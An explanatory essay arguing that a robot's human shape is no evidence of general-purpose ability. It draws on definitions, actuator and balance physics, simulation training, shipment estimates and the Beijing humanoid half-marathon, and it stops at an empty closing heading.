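# Humanoid Form and General-Purpose Robot Capability: Why a Human Shape Is Not Evidence of Human Ability

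## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A humanoid robot has roughly a person's body plan: a torso, a head, two arms and usually two legs. Waseda University built one, WABOT-1, in the early 1970s, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an October 2026 MIT Technology Review article, reports that companies shipped roughly 15,000 humanoids in 2025, nearly 90% of them Chinese-made. Many humanoid companies want to build a general-purpose robot, meaning one that can reliably do many different tasks, including new ones, in places nobody arranged for it, without rebuilding or lengthy retraining. Having a human shape is separate from having this ability, but people often take the shape as a sign of it.

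In the same article, "AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon", Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the Oregon company Agility Robotics, said that it is easy to make a robot that looks like a person and far harder to make one that moves like a person. Hurst had written much the same in the journal Science Robotics in August 2026. The author's version, Agility Robotics' *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware*, adds that the difficulty is greatest "when it makes contact with the physical world". Two bodies with the same outline can differ in joint friction, inertia and how far they give when pushed. A robot can copy a human stride convincingly until an unexpected step down reveals these differences.

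Hurst sells robots, as do most of the prominent people in this argument. The article discloses Hurst's equity in Agility, whose two-legged robot Digit moves plastic bins in warehouses. Agility's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 5 November 2026, after a merger and financing that raised about $465 million before expenses. *First humanoid robot on the street* (Turoczy, 2026) quotes the company's release, which calls it a "pure-play humanoid robotics company". Three years earlier, Hurst made a point of calling Digit "human-centric" and not humanoid, as *Robot startups see huge market in replacing human workers* (O'Brien, 2023) reported. Among the optimists, Elon Musk's Tesla is developing the Optimus humanoid, Brett Adcock runs the humanoid maker Figure AI, and Jensen Huang's Nvidia sells the chips. Brooks, a leading sceptic, also has a robot company, Robust.AI. University researchers have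 a smaller commercial stake, though in a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol granted that humanoids are "boosting the field". Hurst's remark lowers expectations of humanoids in general, but it also suits a firm that competes on its mechanics, so it needs support from other sources.

### Five properties under one word

"Humanoid" has no settled definition. The final draft of the International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary, ISO (2021), defines it as a "robot with body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human". A draft revision, ISO (2025), keeps that wording and adds a note that moving includes both travelling on the lower limbs and manipulating with the upper ones. On a strict reading, a robot with a perfect human outline but useless hands would not qualify. A US Senate bill of November 2025 instead uses shape, covering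 a head, torso, arms and legs "or any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". A study group at the engineers' association IEEE (2025) gave up on a definition because requiring any single feature made the category too narrow, while admitting every robot with some human-like feature made it too wide to be useful. It recommended sorting all robots by structure, capabilities and use.

If "humanoid form" means only a robot's human-like shape, then dynamic movement, manipulation, autonomy and range of tasks are separate matters, each with its own test.

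Shape is the easiest to check, because a photograph shows whether a robot has a head, a torso and limbs. For a closer comparison, engineers measure proportions and count degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways a joint can move. A simple hinge has one, and a shoulder that swings forward, lifts sideways and twists has three. (ISO advises against this usage. In its vocabulary, a degree of freedom is one of the six variables that define a body's motion in space, and a robot's joints have "axes". The IEEE group still counts degrees of freedom in arms.) The count describes what a body could do with a good enough controller, so it is the same whether the robot is on or off.

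Dynamic movement, such as walking or running, relies on momentum and constant correction, so a robot moving this way falls if its motors stop. IEEE offers a scale for dynamic movement based on the support polygon, the area marked out by the robot's points of contact with the ground. A robot can stand unpowered if its centre of mass stays above that area. On the scale, a robot fixed in place rates 0, and a mobile robot that stays up when turned off rates 1. A robot that must balance actively rates 2, one that steps or jumps to keep its balance rates 3, and one that also grips its surroundings, such as a handrail, rates 4. A finer measure would be the size of the shove or unexpected drop that a robot can withstand.

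Manipulation means moving and changing objects with arms and hands, and dexterity is skilled manipulation that adjusts to contact, slip and force. An end effector is the device at the end of a robot's arm, such as a gripper, a suction cup, a welding gun or a hand with fingers. IEEE's scale for manipulation gives 0 to a robot that cannot manipulate anything, 2 to a single arm with at least three degrees of freedom, and 4 to several such arms whose reach overlaps. These scores rate equipment, whereas measuring skill requires testing the robot on objects and recording how many attempts succeed, how long each takes, how many objects break, and how the results change with different objects.

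Autonomy is the share of a task that the robot does with no person controlling or correcting it. Its opposite is teleoperation, in which a person at a distance controls the robot's motion in real time. A log of interventions measures autonomy, either as minutes of human control per hour of work or as tasks finished between interventions. A robot acting by itself usually runs a policy, which is a program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. In most current systems, the policy is a trained neural network. It may run a whole task or only keep the robot upright while a person steers. Learning is distinct from autonomy. IEEE scores learning separately, and a robot at the bottom of that scale, running on hand-written rules, can still work alone all day.

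Breadth of tasks is the hardest to measure, because it concerns cases that nobody has tried yet. A fair test uses tasks, objects and rooms that were not in the robot's training, allows no retraining, and records the fraction of tasks the robot completes. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked a similar question, whether Digit or Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," Hurst answered for Digit. Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, did not think the problem was "totally solved". Both robots could probably manage a particular staircase or door, but breadth requires managing unfamiliar ones too.

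### Three machines compared

The levels below describe a two-legged robot that dances to a script, a pair of arms bolted to a table that fold laundry under a learned policy, and an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner. They are based on IEEE's scales, which the study group offers only as examples.

| | Scripted dancer | Laundry-folding arms | Robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Full human outline | Two arms, no body | Nothing human |
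| Dynamic movement | Yes (level 3) | None (level 0) | None; rolls, and stays up unpowered (level 1) |
| Manipulation | Equipment for it (level 4), no use of it | Handles soft, shifting cloth (level 4) | None (level 0) |
| Autonomy | Keeps its own balance, decides nothing else | High while folding | High for a whole cleaning run |
| Breadth of tasks | One routine on a prepared floor | Garments like those in its training | One task, in homes its makers never saw |

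None of the three robots is general-purpose. The dancer ranks first on shape and dynamic movement but does no work. Because the manipulation grade depends on hardware, the dancer gets the same grade as the arms if its own arms have enough joints, even though it has never picked up a sock. Outsiders often can't tell how autonomous a real dancing robot is. Staged videos usually rely on a preprogrammed routine or a person with a remote control, according to the Bloomberg columnist Black (2026) in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*. The vacuum looks least like a person but copes best with places that nobody prepared for it.

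Legs explain dynamic movement better than the human shape does, although the shape and the movement occur together in this small group. According to Quanta Magazine, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot trotted up stairs and recovered from kicks in 2015, while the humanoids of the time constantly fell over. Several companies now sell robots with two arms on a wheeled base, nicknamed "mermaids", which can have a human upper body but cannot walk. Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) uses them to show how blurred the category has become.

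The three machines show that a robot can have a human shape without the abilities, and some of the abilities without the shape, so looking at the body is a poor test of ability. Because they were hand-picked, they cannot show how often shape and ability go together across the market. Measuring that would require scoring a large sample of robots on all five properties. *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, takes a similar position on autonomy. It treats form and level of autonomy as independent axes and holds that most bodies can go with most levels. It also argues that lawmakers use the body as a proxy for autonomy because the standards give them so little guidance on measuring autonomy itself.

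A robot's body limits what it can do but does not settle how much of that it can actually do. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says that a robot's form "determines in large part what the robot can do". This is right about limits, since no program will get a vacuum cleaner to fold a shirt. But a robot within those limits may still lack the ability to do a job, and the job may depend on only a few parts of its body. Robot arms that fold shirts need grippers and reach, and adding a head would not help them.

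### The inference and where it fails

Set out in steps, the reasoning that leads from a human-looking machine to human ability goes like this:

1. People have this shape.
2. People can do almost any manual task.
3. This machine has the shape.
4. So this machine can do those tasks, or soon will.

Similar claims are common, though few people would endorse this one in that form. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, describes a common belief in San Francisco's AI circles that AI in humanoid bodies will soon take over all physical labour. Huang claimed in January 2026 that humanoids would reach human-level ability that year. Brooks, in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), thinks the robots' human appearance lures people in, much as chatbots' fluent language does.

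The first three steps can all be true and the conclusion false. A shop-window mannequin, for example, satisfies the third. The argument also needs the premise that the shape is *sufficient* for the ability, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" with a human brain behind it, for instance through teleoperation. If that is right, the same body can do a great deal with a person in control and much less without one, and its shape can't explain the difference. Tedrake was giving an expert opinion, not a measurement. Hurst disagrees about the remedy, arguing that software alone will not make up for the wrong friction, inertia and compliance. But their disagreement is about controllers and mechanics, and neither thinks a human shape is what robots lack.

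The humanoids of 2015 already had heads, arms and legs. Today's humanoids fall less because they have better electric motors and because engineers train walking policies in simulation. In the AIhub discussion, Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin gives a similar account of the robots at RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. So progress can be fast, but it comes from changes that are not visible in a photograph.

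The words "or soon will" allow a better argument. Optimists usually add that the AI behind chatbots will supply whatever the body lacks, for example through vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. This premise turns the argument from a simple mistake into a forecast about AI. The human shape then adds very little support, since the same AI could control a pair of arms on wheels. Builders of humanoids know that the shape is not enough. Brooks reports that they see human-like manipulation as the whole reason for making such robots and accept that they still have to achieve it.

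A weaker claim still holds, that the human shape removes some obstacles. Doorways, stairs, shelves and hand tools suit a human body, so a robot with that body would need fewer changes to its surroundings. IEEE's list of possible reasons for giving a robot a human form puts "acting in environments built for humans" in a separate class from "replicating human capability for general action". Hurst defends the weaker claim on mechanical grounds. An upright body with a narrow footprint fits a hallway and can still reach a high shelf, and legs can step to a new spot after a push. Hurst sees no need for exact human proportions or five fingers, and compares them to the flapping wings on early flying machines. Adcock's company, Figure, is stricter about the human form and holds that only true humanoids can get around effectively in a world built for people.

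Biswas describes the argument for humanoids as one for a "drop-in replacement" for a person, and objects that it assumes humanoids work, which is "absolutely not the case" today. That objection applies only to current robots, so the claim could still prove true later. A proper test would give a humanoid and a wheeled two-armed robot equally good policies and the same list of jobs. If the wheeled robot failed mostly at stairs and in tight spaces, and such places were common in the work customers want done, legs would justify the added difficulty of balancing. If both robots failed mostly when picking things up, legs would make little difference.

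## Building a body with a human outline

A company can buy most of the parts for a machine with a head, two arms and two legs. The frame is usually aluminium, steel and moulded plastic. Each joint has an actuator, which combines an electric motor, gears that reduce the motor's speed and increase its turning force, and a sensor that measures the joint's angle. Some joints use a screw instead of gears to convert the motor's rotation into a straight push. A lithium battery in the torso powers the motors. Cameras capture the view ahead, and a motion sensor in the body tracks tilt and acceleration. An onboard computer reads the cameras and sensors and sends every motor a new command, typically hundreds of times a second.

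Much of this equipment already existed for electric cars. *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, describes humanoids powered by car-type batteries and a robot from the carmaker XPeng that uses the sensors and software of a self-driving car. A few parts are harder to get. One German and two Japanese firms supply 90% of the special ball screws used for precise positioning, and most leading Chinese makers rely on Nvidia's products. Even so, China's economic planning agency counts around 150 Chinese companies making humanoids. One of them, AgiBot of Shanghai, was founded in 2023, built its 5,000th robot in December 2025 and passed 10,000 less than four months later, according to a document from Japan's Aichi Prefecture. Such a young company could hardly have built so many robots if giving them a human outline were the main difficulty.

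Humanoid robots vary widely in size and price. Unitree lists its G1 at about 1.3 metres and 35 kg, with 23 degrees of freedom in the basic version and roughly two hours of battery life. It costs $13,500 before tax and shipping, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). Boston Dynamics lists its electric Atlas at about 1.9 metres and 90 kg, with 56 degrees of freedom and about four hours of battery life. MERICS puts the Atlas's price at €120,000 or more and calls the two robots comparable, although the G1 is about 0.6 metres shorter and less than half the weight. UBTech's Walker S2 is 1.76 metres tall and changes its own battery. UBTech doesn't publish its price, but the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* reports sales of 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, and its revenue information implies an average of about 760,000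 yuan each.

Humanoid robots range in price from about $200,000 for Agility's Digit to $3,555 for a model that the technology writer John Koetsier covered under a headline describing it as slow, basic and cheap. Digit costs more than fifty times as much, but very little of that difference is due to a more human outline.

### Human-shaped machines before capable ones

Builders designed machines with a human outline centuries before they had any of these parts. Leonardo da Vinci designed a mechanical knight in the 15th century. *Robot as Humanoid*, an episode of Red Hat's podcast on the history of technology, credits him with building it, though only drawings survive. Modern reconstructions use cables and pulleys to sit up, move their arms and raise their visors. The knight had no sensors, so it could only repeat its built-in movements.

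Westinghouse, the American electrical company, showed Elektro at the New York World's Fair in 1939. Elektro stood about seven feet tall, played recorded speech, smoked cigarettes and rolled on wheels in its feet. An operator gave it commands through a telephone, but its circuits responded to the rhythm of the syllables, not the meaning of the words.

WABOT-1 was a more serious attempt. According to Red Hat, Ichiro Kato's laboratory at Waseda University wanted a robot with universal capabilities and believed that the human form was the way to get one in a world built for people. The laboratory began the project around 1970 and completed the robot in 1973. WABOT-1 walked unsteadily, could carry objects, had a basic sense of touch, and held slow, very limited conversations in Japanese. Its successor, WABOT-2, could read music and play an electric organ, an impressive ability but much narrower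 than the universal capabilities the laboratory had wanted.

Honda unveiled ASIMO in 2000. The child-sized robot walked, climbed stairs and later ran, and in demonstrations it poured drinks. Honda never sold it and stopped developing it in 2018. Boston Dynamics introduced Atlas in 2013 with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The first version was hydraulic, weighed about 150 kg and drew power through a cable. In DARPA's 2015 disaster-response contest, Atlas robots slowly opened doors and turned valves while people guided them remotely. Later versions did parkour on courses the engineers had laid out.

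This order partly reflects the builders' aims. Westinghouse wanted to draw a crowd to its stand, so it began with the looks. WABOT-1 is better evidence, because Kato's group wanted general ability from the start and chose the human form as a means to it. Half a century later, that ability is still missing. Over the same decades, robot arms bolted to factory floors, which look nothing like a whole person, came to do a large share of the world's welding and assembly. MERICS reports that China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, compared with 12,800 humanoids.

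### How many humanoids, and who counts them

The figure of roughly 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 is in the middle of the published estimates. The research firm Omdia estimated about 13,000 (reported in TechNode, 2026), and the market researcher IDC counted around 18,000 (reported in CGTN, 2026). Counterpoint Research estimated 16,000 installations in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. A tally by maker on the website Aigazine is closest to the 15,000 figure. It adds up to about 14,700, and the Chinese firms it names account for 88% of that total. Estimates of the Chinese share vary less, with the bank Barclays putting it at about 85% (reported in Fortune, 2026) and MERICS at about 90%.

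For the first half of 2026 the counts differ more, and the breakdown shows where.

| Counted by | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,400 |

The first row comes from a California research firm, as reported by GDN Online, and the second from Counterpoint Research (2026). The IDC figures are from Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. The last column is calculated from the others. IDC has the highest total even though it credits Unitree with the fewest robots. It counts twice as many humanoids from the smaller makers, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about which makers and machines to count.

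IDC's category includes human-like and "semi-human" machines, typically with a torso, a head and two arms. Tarre (2026), in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*, reports that two-legged models earned 66.3% of the market's revenue that year. The remaining third or so apparently went to humanoids without legs, most of them presumably on wheels. Counterpoint includes Galbot, a company known for two-armed robots on wheels. Omdia published its 2025 total in a report on "general-purpose embodied robotics", a title that implies these machines have general-purpose ability. The total includes AgiBot, whose range has full-size, half-size and wheeled robots (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Unitree objected to being ranked this way. According to Jiemian's *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*, the company said it had delivered more than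 5,500 humanoids in 2025, not counting wheeled and dual-arm machines, which was about 30% above Omdia's estimate.

Many humanoid robots are smaller than an adult. Of the about 5,200 robots IDC credited to AgiBot in 2025, only 1,300 were full-size. A half-size robot has a human outline but cannot reach a high shelf, so it loses one of the practical benefits of the shape.

Chinese industry bodies give much higher numbers. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports one alliance's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped over 30,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites another body that put China's shipments above 40,000. These bodies exist to promote the industry, so the research firms' lower figures are safer to use.

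The third-quarter figures are clearer. Smart Analytics Global estimates 16,500 shipments, 97% of them by Chinese vendors. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint puts the quarter above 16,000 and the year so far above 38,000. On either count, companies shipped about as many humanoids in three months as in all of 2025. Shipments grew under any of these definitions, but the figures don't measure what the robots can do.

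### A geared joint compared with muscle and tendon

A human outline leaves out most of what makes a human body good at physical work. Muscles give way on contact, and tendons store and return energy. Soft skin spreads pressure and is full of sensors, while the hard shell of a typical humanoid has few or none.

A small electric motor spins fast but produces little torque, so engineers put gears between the motor and the limb it moves. Gears with a ratio of 100 make the joint turn 100 times slower than the motor and, ignoring friction, with 100 times the torque. But anything that pushes on the limb from outside has to spin the motor backwards through the same gears, which multiply the inertia of the motor's spinning part by the square of the ratio, in this case 10,000. The limb therefore feels rigid, and a sudden knock strains the gear teeth before the motor has time to turn.

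Lower gearing makes the joint give much more easily when pushed, because at a ratio of 10 the multiplier falls to 100. But the motor must supply ten times the turning force to hold the same load. The same motor needs about ten times the current to do this and produces about a hundred times the heat, since heat in the windings rises with the square of the current. Designers therefore fit bigger motors, which add weight that the other joints have to carry.

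A muscle can only pull, so the body uses muscles in opposing pairs. The joint swings freely when both relax and stiffens when both tighten. People adjust this stiffness constantly, staying loose to catch an egg and going rigid to push a car. Tendons, which join muscle to bone, act as springs. The Achilles tendon stores energy as it stretches when a runner's foot lands, and returns most of it at push-off.

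Engineers can imitate some of this. They can put a real spring between the gears and the limb, which makes positioning less precise, or program the motor to behave like a spring, pushing back harder the further something moves the limb. The programmed spring reacts only as fast as its sensors and motor allow, and it loses energy as heat both when the limb pushes against it and when it pushes back. Tinelli says in the newsletter article *Robots That Work* that researchers are working on energy-recycling tendons for humanoids, but that production robots are "nowhere close" to having them.

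Tinelli adds that standing still can draw enough current to risk overheating the actuators. A motor holding a knee bent does no mechanical work because nothing moves, so all the electrical energy it draws becomes heat. Muscles also burn energy when they hold a load, but people mostly avoid the problem by standing with nearly straight legs, so that their bones carry the weight. A robot can also straighten its legs, or use a brake, but it is then less ready to keep its balance if shoved.

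People also store far more energy per kilogram than robots do. A kilogram of body fat holds roughly 9 kilowatt-hours, while a kilogram of good lithium cells holds about a quarter of one. Muscles convert only about a fifth to a quarter of their energy into work, a smaller share than motors do, but fat still delivers around ten times as much work per kilogram. This is one reason a person can work a full shift and most humanoids can't on a single battery.

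Motors hold an angle very precisely, do not tire, and can turn all the way round. DeGeurin (2026), in *Scientists created artificial, life-like muscles for humanoid robots*, considers rigid motors fine for walking and lifting but too coarse for the small movements of fingers and eyes. The article describes an artificial muscle that University of Pennsylvania engineers tested in a robot hand that struck piano keys with varying force and in a pair of eyes that held a steady gaze. Shu Yang, one of the engineers, said that such a muscle has to be both strong and flexible, and that few materials are. The tests used a hand and a pair of eyes on their own, so the muscle is still some way from replacing the motors in a whole body.

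### Why bodies do not get cheaper like chips

Brooks calls it a fallacy to expect, as optimists often do, that humanoids will become exponentially cheaper the way computers did. He attributes the fall in computing costs to a peculiarity of digital circuits, which only have to detect whether a current is flowing and can do so with a large current or a tiny one. Engineers could therefore keep shrinking the current and the material that carried it. They halved the number of electrons about 22 times, reducing it by a factor of about four million, and the circuits still worked.

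A robot's joint can't be shrunk as much as a chip, because it has to produce force. Lifting a 10 kg box by one metre takes about 98 joules, however modern the robot. The gear teeth need enough steel to bear the load, the motor needs enough copper and magnet to produce the force, and the battery needs enough active material to store the energy. Brooks guesses that today's machines may be about four times as large as their work requires, which might eventually allow the price to halve twice, compared with 22 halvings for chips.

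Recent price drops are weaker evidence against this than they look, because average prices also depend on which models are sold. Unitree's average humanoid sold for the equivalent of about 13.4 million yen in 2023 and 3.8 million in 2025, according to Aichi Prefecture. That is a drop of about 70% in two years, which chips have rarely exceeded, but part of it comes from selling smaller robots. Unitree's first humanoid, the H1, was the height of an adult, and its main product is now the child-sized G1. Averages for the whole market have the same weakness. IDC reports a fall from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in the year to mid-2026, yet its own totals for 2025 work out at only about $24,000 a robot. A change in the mix of models or a revision of the figures can evidently move the average as much as a change in manufacturing cost.

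Brooks's fourfold limit is probably too strict as a price forecast. It is based only on the amount of material, but mass production also saves on labour, tooling and suppliers' margins. Lithium battery packs, for example, have become roughly 90% cheaper since 2010. But even a tenfold fall in price is little more than three halvings, and savings of this kind shrink as a product matures. The objection therefore does not undermine Brooks's main point that robot bodies will not repeat the history of chips.

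Humanoids may pay for themselves without price falls anything like those of chips. MERICS puts the average Chinese industrial humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan and cites a brokerage's estimate that buyers would break even at 160,000, the cost of a worker for two years. The price would have to fall to roughly a third to a half of today's, which even Brooks's limit allows. But this estimate holds only if the robot does as much as the worker, and UBTech's founder says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. At half the work, the break-even price drops to 80,000 yuan, about a sixth to a quarter of today's price, so doubling the robot's output would help a buyer as much as halving its price.

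## Balancing, walking and falling

An adult-sized humanoid's centre of mass is nearly a metre above two small feet, so its motors have to keep correcting its balance even when it stands still. Walking is harder because only one foot is on the ground for most of each stride.

### The inverted pendulum

Engineers usually start from a simple model, the linear inverted pendulum. It replaces the robot with a single mass on top of a weightless leg. The mass is at horizontal position x and stays at a constant height z, and the leg touches the ground at p. The ground pushes back along the leg. The vertical part of that push has to equal the robot's weight, since the height does not change. The horizontal part grows as the leg leans, and equals the weight multiplied by (x − p)/z. Dividing by the mass gives:

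acceleration = (g/z)(x − p)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². When the mass is directly above the support, x − p is zero and a motionless robot stays balanced. When the mass is slightly ahead, it accelerates forward, and the acceleration grows as it moves further ahead. An inverted pendulum like this doesn't swing back to the middle as a hanging one does.

An uncorrected lean grows at a rate w, the square root of g/z, where g is gravitational acceleration and z is the height of the centre of mass. If the centre of mass is 0.9 m up, w is about 3.3 per second and the lean doubles roughly every 0.2 seconds. At that rate, a lean of one millimetre would grow to a metre in a little over two seconds. Small robots have less time. If the centre of mass is 0.65 m up, as it might be in Unitree's child-sized G1, the lean doubles in about 0.18 seconds.

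This is why a humanoid needs fast sensors and computing. China's first national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027. According to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they require a robot to measure its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second and to calculate its whole-body movement within 20 milliseconds. An error grows by only about 7% in 20 milliseconds. With a 200-millisecond delay, it would almost double before the correction arrived.

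A robot can move its centre of mass only by changing where and how it pushes on the ground. While a foot is flat on the floor, the pressure spreads across the sole, and the zero-moment point is the point where that pressure balances, with nothing left over to tip the foot. In the pendulum model, this point is p. The ankle motor moves it forward by pressing the toes down and backward by pressing the heel down. Because the floor can only push on the foot, the zero-moment point has to stay inside the support polygon. If balancing would need a point beyond the toes, the foot rolls over its front edge and the robot starts to topple.

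The idea of the zero-moment point is more than half a century old. A traditional walking controller plans the footsteps, then finds a path for the body that keeps the zero-moment point inside the feet, and then drives the joints along that path. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks thinks that most current humanoids still use some version of this method, with force sensors in their soles, although the companies say little about their methods.

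The capture point is where a moving robot has to put its support to stop. It lies at x + v/w, where v is the speed of the centre of mass. Placing p there makes the acceleration in the equation −wv, so the robot brakes in proportion to its speed. It slows smoothly and comes to rest directly above its support.

Suppose a shove gives a stationary robot a speed of 0.5 m/s. With w at 3.3, the capture point is about 15 cm ahead of the centre of mass. A long foot might just reach that far, so the robot could stay in place by pressing down hard with its toes. But if the foot extends only 5 cm to either side of the ankle, a sideways push that gives the robot a speed of about 0.17 m/s is enough to force a step.

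The capture point moves while the leg swings. If the new foot lands 0.3 seconds after the shove and the robot does nothing in the meantime, the capture point moves from 15 cm to about 40 cm ahead of the ankle. If the robot presses on a point 10 cm ahead of the ankle during the swing, the capture point reaches only about 24 cm. A good controller therefore uses the ankle and the step together. In ordinary walking, the robot places each foot a little short of the capture point so that it keeps moving forward.

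The model leaves out the arms, the turning of the trunk and the weight of the legs. It also assumes a constant height, and a robot that follows it closely has to walk with bent knees, which uses extra energy. People let their hips rise and fall. *Human-Like Hip Motion Cuts Modeled Biped Robot Walking Energy by 14%* (Nandi, 2026) reports that imitating this movement cut the energy use of a simulated two-legged robot by about 14%, mostly at the knee of the supporting leg. In running, both feet are off the ground for part of each stride, and during that time there is no p to adjust.

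### Learning to walk in simulation

Engineers used to write most of the rules for walking by hand. Many now let a program find them by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. The program trains a neural network, called a policy, which receives the joint angles, the tilt of the body and a desired speed and direction. The policy sets a target angle for each joint, typically about 50 times a second, and faster controllers in the joints supply the turning force.

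At first the network's outputs are random and the simulated robot collapses. A formula scores each attempt, adding points for staying upright and matching the desired speed, and subtracting them for wasted energy and jerky movements. A fall ends the attempt. The training program then adjusts the network to make the actions that led to higher scores more likely. This takes an enormous number of attempts, but simulated robots do not break, and a computer can run thousands of them at once. Even at real-world speed, 4,000 copies practising for an hour collect more than five months of experience.

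A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the differences. For example, a network that learned on a simulated floor with perfect grip may slip on a real one. Engineers reduce this problem by randomly giving each simulated copy of the robot a slightly different mass, floor friction, motor strength and sensor delay, and by pushing it at random moments. A policy that works across all of these variations will probably work on the real robot too. The drawback is that a gait that is safe on every simulated floor is rarely the fastest on any one of them.

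Reinforcement learning that scores a robot only on speed and balance often produces odd gaits that stamp or shuffle. For a more natural style, engineers record a person's movements, adjust them to the robot's proportions and joint limits, and add points for staying close to the recording. The robot still has to learn to balance, because its weight and strength differ from the person's and an exact replay would make it fall. This method can also produce dances and martial arts routines. Because a robot's human-looking stride may come from a recording its makers chose, it is poor evidence of any wider human ability.

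In the last step, engineers copy the finished network onto the real robot, often without further training, and test the robot in a safety harness. If it behaves differently than it did in simulation, they measure what caused the difference, correct the simulator and train again. According to Nvidia's promotional page *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, Agility used Nvidia's simulation tools, Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, to develop whole-body control for its Digit robot.

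These methods partly address Hurst's point about friction, inertia and compliance, because they train a policy to tolerate errors in all three. But randomisation covers only the variations the engineers thought to include, and it cannot make a joint faster or more flexible than its motor and gears allow.

Brooks also objects that the learning methods depend on a very stiff body, whereas people's springy bodies almost walk by themselves. Some machines can walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computer. A commenter on the essay, apparently speaking for Agility, replied that early versions of Digit had fibreglass springs, but that control has improved enough for motors to provide the springiness instead, with advantages for control and ease of construction. Springiness from motors does not recover energy as a tendon does, so Brooks's comparison still holds for efficiency but is now a weaker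 argument about agility.

### The Beijing half marathon

The best public measure of recent progress is a 21.1 km race in Beijing that humanoids ran in April 2025 and again in April 2026. *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) lists 20 teams in the first race, and *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon* (Yang and Li, 2026) reports that six finished. *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026) reports 102 teams and 47 finishers in the second race.

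| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 102 |
| Finishers | 6 (30%) | 47 (46%) |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Winner's average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
| Winner's guidance | Wireless guided tracking | Autonomous navigation |
| Finishers without remote control | No separate category | 18 |

The winning time fell by more than two-thirds in a year. The 2026 winner, an autonomous robot built by the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, was almost seven minutes faster than the human world record of 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon the month before. A remote-controlled Honor robot finished in 48:19, but the rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Who is Winner?*, 2026). Its official time was therefore about 57:59, and it lost to the autonomous robot.

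Autonomy improved too. The 2025 winner did not need a handheld remote, but Global Times describes it as relying on wireless technology for "guided tracking". In 2026 about 40% of the teams chose autonomous navigation, according to China Daily (2026). Of these roughly 41 teams, 18 (about 44%) finished, compared with 29 (about 48%) of the roughly 61 remote-controlled teams. Autonomy therefore made little difference to the chance of finishing, unless the stronger teams were more likely to choose it, as Honor did.

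Falls became less common, although the reports describe individual accidents and give no totals. Tao and colleagues recall that in 2025 robots tripped in mid-stride while handlers rushed to steady them, and many struggled to balance even at the start. In 2026 nearly all the robots started steadily. One still fell flat at the start line and another bumped into a barrier, according to *Humanoid Robot Sprints Past Human Half-Marathon World Record* (2026). The winner's speed is no guide to the performance of the 55 teams that did not finish within the limit of three hours and 40 minutes.

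The race course was more varied than a fixed track, with slopes, curves, narrow sections and more than ten types of terrain, but more controlled than an ordinary street. Robots started 30 seconds apart and ran in lanes separate from the 12,000 human runners, and a judge in a golf cart followed each robot. Teams could also change batteries during the race, an option human runners do not have. *How AI is transforming human robots* (Powrie, 2026) reports that the rules penalised battery changes more heavily than the year before.

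Powrie attributes the faster times to stronger hip and knee motors, lighter legs, liquid cooling and better control software. Honor built its robot for running, with legs 90 to 95 cm long to imitate elite athletes. Reuters' *Humanoid robots race past humans in Beijing half-marathon, showing rapid advances* (2026) quotes Honor engineer Du Xiaodi, who argued that the work on cooling and structural reliability would eventually help industrial robots. This is plausible, since overheating also limits how long a humanoid can stand or hold a load, but better-cooled, more reliable components do not give a robot new skills.

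Progress continued later in the year at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, where the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) reports the result and suggests laundry as a better test of whether robots are ready for everyday life.

### What a running robot still can't do

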